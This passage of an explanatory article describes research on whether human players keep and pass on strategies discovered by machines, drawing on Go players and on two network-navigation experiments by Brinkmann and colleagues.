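The timing alone doesn't prove that the programs caused the improvement. *Computers and chess masters* describes stronger evidence from South Korea, where Go players who had no access to the new programs during military service did not improve significantly, while players with access did. It also reports that the quality of moves rose by about half a percentage point in the first year after a free program came out and levelled off at about two points within another year. Younger players gained much more than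 older ones.

Go players still check their ideas against the programs every day, so we can't tell from their games whether people would keep what they have learned and pass it on if the programs disappeared.

### A discovery that faded

Psychologists study this kind of transmission in chains, where each participant sees only what the previous one did. Brinkmann, Gezerli and colleagues (2022), in *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, put an algorithm into such chains. Participants saw six points connected by arrows, and following an arrow gained or lost them between 20 and 140 points. They first watched the previous player's path on the same network and saw its score, then had 15 seconds to choose their own path of eight moves.

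People do badly at this task when the best path begins with a large loss, because they tend to stop thinking about what comes after it. Suppose one move costs 100 points and leads to moves worth 280, and another gains 20 and leads to moves worth 60. The first is better, by 180 to 80. In the researchers' model of human players, people count later gains at 55 per cent of their value after a large loss and at 80 per cent otherwise. They would value the two options at

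−100 + 0.55 × 280 = 54 and 20 + 0.80 × 60 = 68

and choose the second. The researchers gave the algorithm the opposite tendency, with 95 per cent after a large loss and 50 per cent otherwise. It would value the options at 166 and 50 and choose the first. They also tuned the algorithm so that it would score about as well as people in general.

The 177 participants formed 1,600 chains of eight players, two chains for each of 800 networks. In one chain of each pair, the algorithm played second. On networks where avoiding losses was a mistake, the person right after the algorithm scored about 31 points more than players without an algorithm before them. The next person scored about 13 points more, which could have been due to chance, and no benefit remained after that.

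Participants did not know when they were watching an algorithm, so they can't have been prejudiced against it. They copied successful paths more often than poor ones, but when two paths had the same score, they copied about 17 per cent fewer moves from the algorithm's. They were also less likely to copy other people's paths if those included large losses. The algorithm's discoveries faded because they required accepting losses, which people dislike doing, and when one person avoided a loss, the next person saw a path without it.

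### A discovery that lasted

A later experiment gave the machine's discovery a better chance. In *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,155 people and divided them into 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of the populations, three of the first-generation players were machines, and all later players were human.

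The task was again to collect points by moving through a network, but players saw only the links that led from their current position. Someone who always took the largest immediate gain could earn at most 200 points on each of ten moves, or 2,000 in total. To reach the links worth 400, a player had to accept three losses of 50 first. The best possible score was therefore

3 × (−50) + 7 × 400 = 2,650

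The machines practised on 1,000 networks and found this strategy in under five minutes. None of the 195 people in the first generation found it. People avoided the paths that would have revealed it, and their odds of taking three losses were about 70 per cent lower than if they had moved at random.

Players in later generations saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from. They watched that player solve four networks, repeated the moves, and then solved each network themselves. Afterwards, they played new networks, which the next generation could watch. They knew that some players might be machines, but not which ones.

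In nine of the 15 populations that began with machines, people used the strategy in every later generation. In the other six, people learned it at first but later lost it. In the 15 populations without machines, one person out of 600 discovered the strategy, and four others learned it from that person.

About 87 per cent of participants chose to learn from the highest scorer available. As a result, everyone in the last generation of the populations with machines could trace what they had learned back to a machine. Players in these populations earned about 405 points more than players in populations without machines in the first generation after the machines, and 229 points more in the last. Five generations are too few to tell whether this advantage would have levelled off.

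### What made the difference

Brinkmann and colleagues propose three conditions for a machine's discovery to last. People must be unlikely to find it themselves, able to learn it from one another, and able to see that it works better. In computer simulations with 20 generations, good strategies died out when they were hard to pass on, or when chance affected the scores so much that learners couldn't tell who was worth copying.

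The 2022 chains largely failed the third condition, because participants had only one person to learn from and could not choose who it was. They also had only one chance to pass a solution on. Suppose each learner who watches a good player has a 30 per cent chance of learning the strategy. In a single chain, the strategy survives four generations with a probability of 0.3⁴, or less than 1 per cent. If each generation is instead a group of eight who can all find a good player to watch, the probability that at least one of them learns it is 1 − 0.7⁸, or 94 per cent, and the strategy survives four generations about 79 per cent of the time.

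The experiments differed in other ways. In the later one, the machine's advantage was larger, learners watched four demonstrations instead of one, and they learned a rule that worked on every network instead of a path through a particular one. Any of these could have helped, so the comparison can't show which mattered most.

Brinkmann and colleagues also adjusted the task to a narrow range of difficulty. In pilot studies, people found simple strategies without any help from machines, and could not learn strategies that required long, precise sequences of moves. The figure of nine populations out of 15 therefore can't be used to estimate how often people will keep what machines discover in general. The researchers give AlphaFold as an example of a machine whose discoveries have not become human intuitions.

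There is some evidence that players understood the strategy that lasted. The researchers asked players to write down their approach to the task and did not show these notes to anyone else. In each generation that followed the machines, about 30 to 50 per cent of players wrote that they deliberately accepted losses, compared with almost nobody in the other populations. The machines had provided no written or spoken explanation, so these players had worked out the rule from the moves, and they could use it on networks they had never seen.

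Understanding a rule also includes knowing where it would fail, which the experiment could not test. The researchers had already removed the networks on which taking the largest immediate gain beat seeking out losses, about 9 per cent of those they had generated, so participants never had to recognise a network on which the machine's strategy was wrong.
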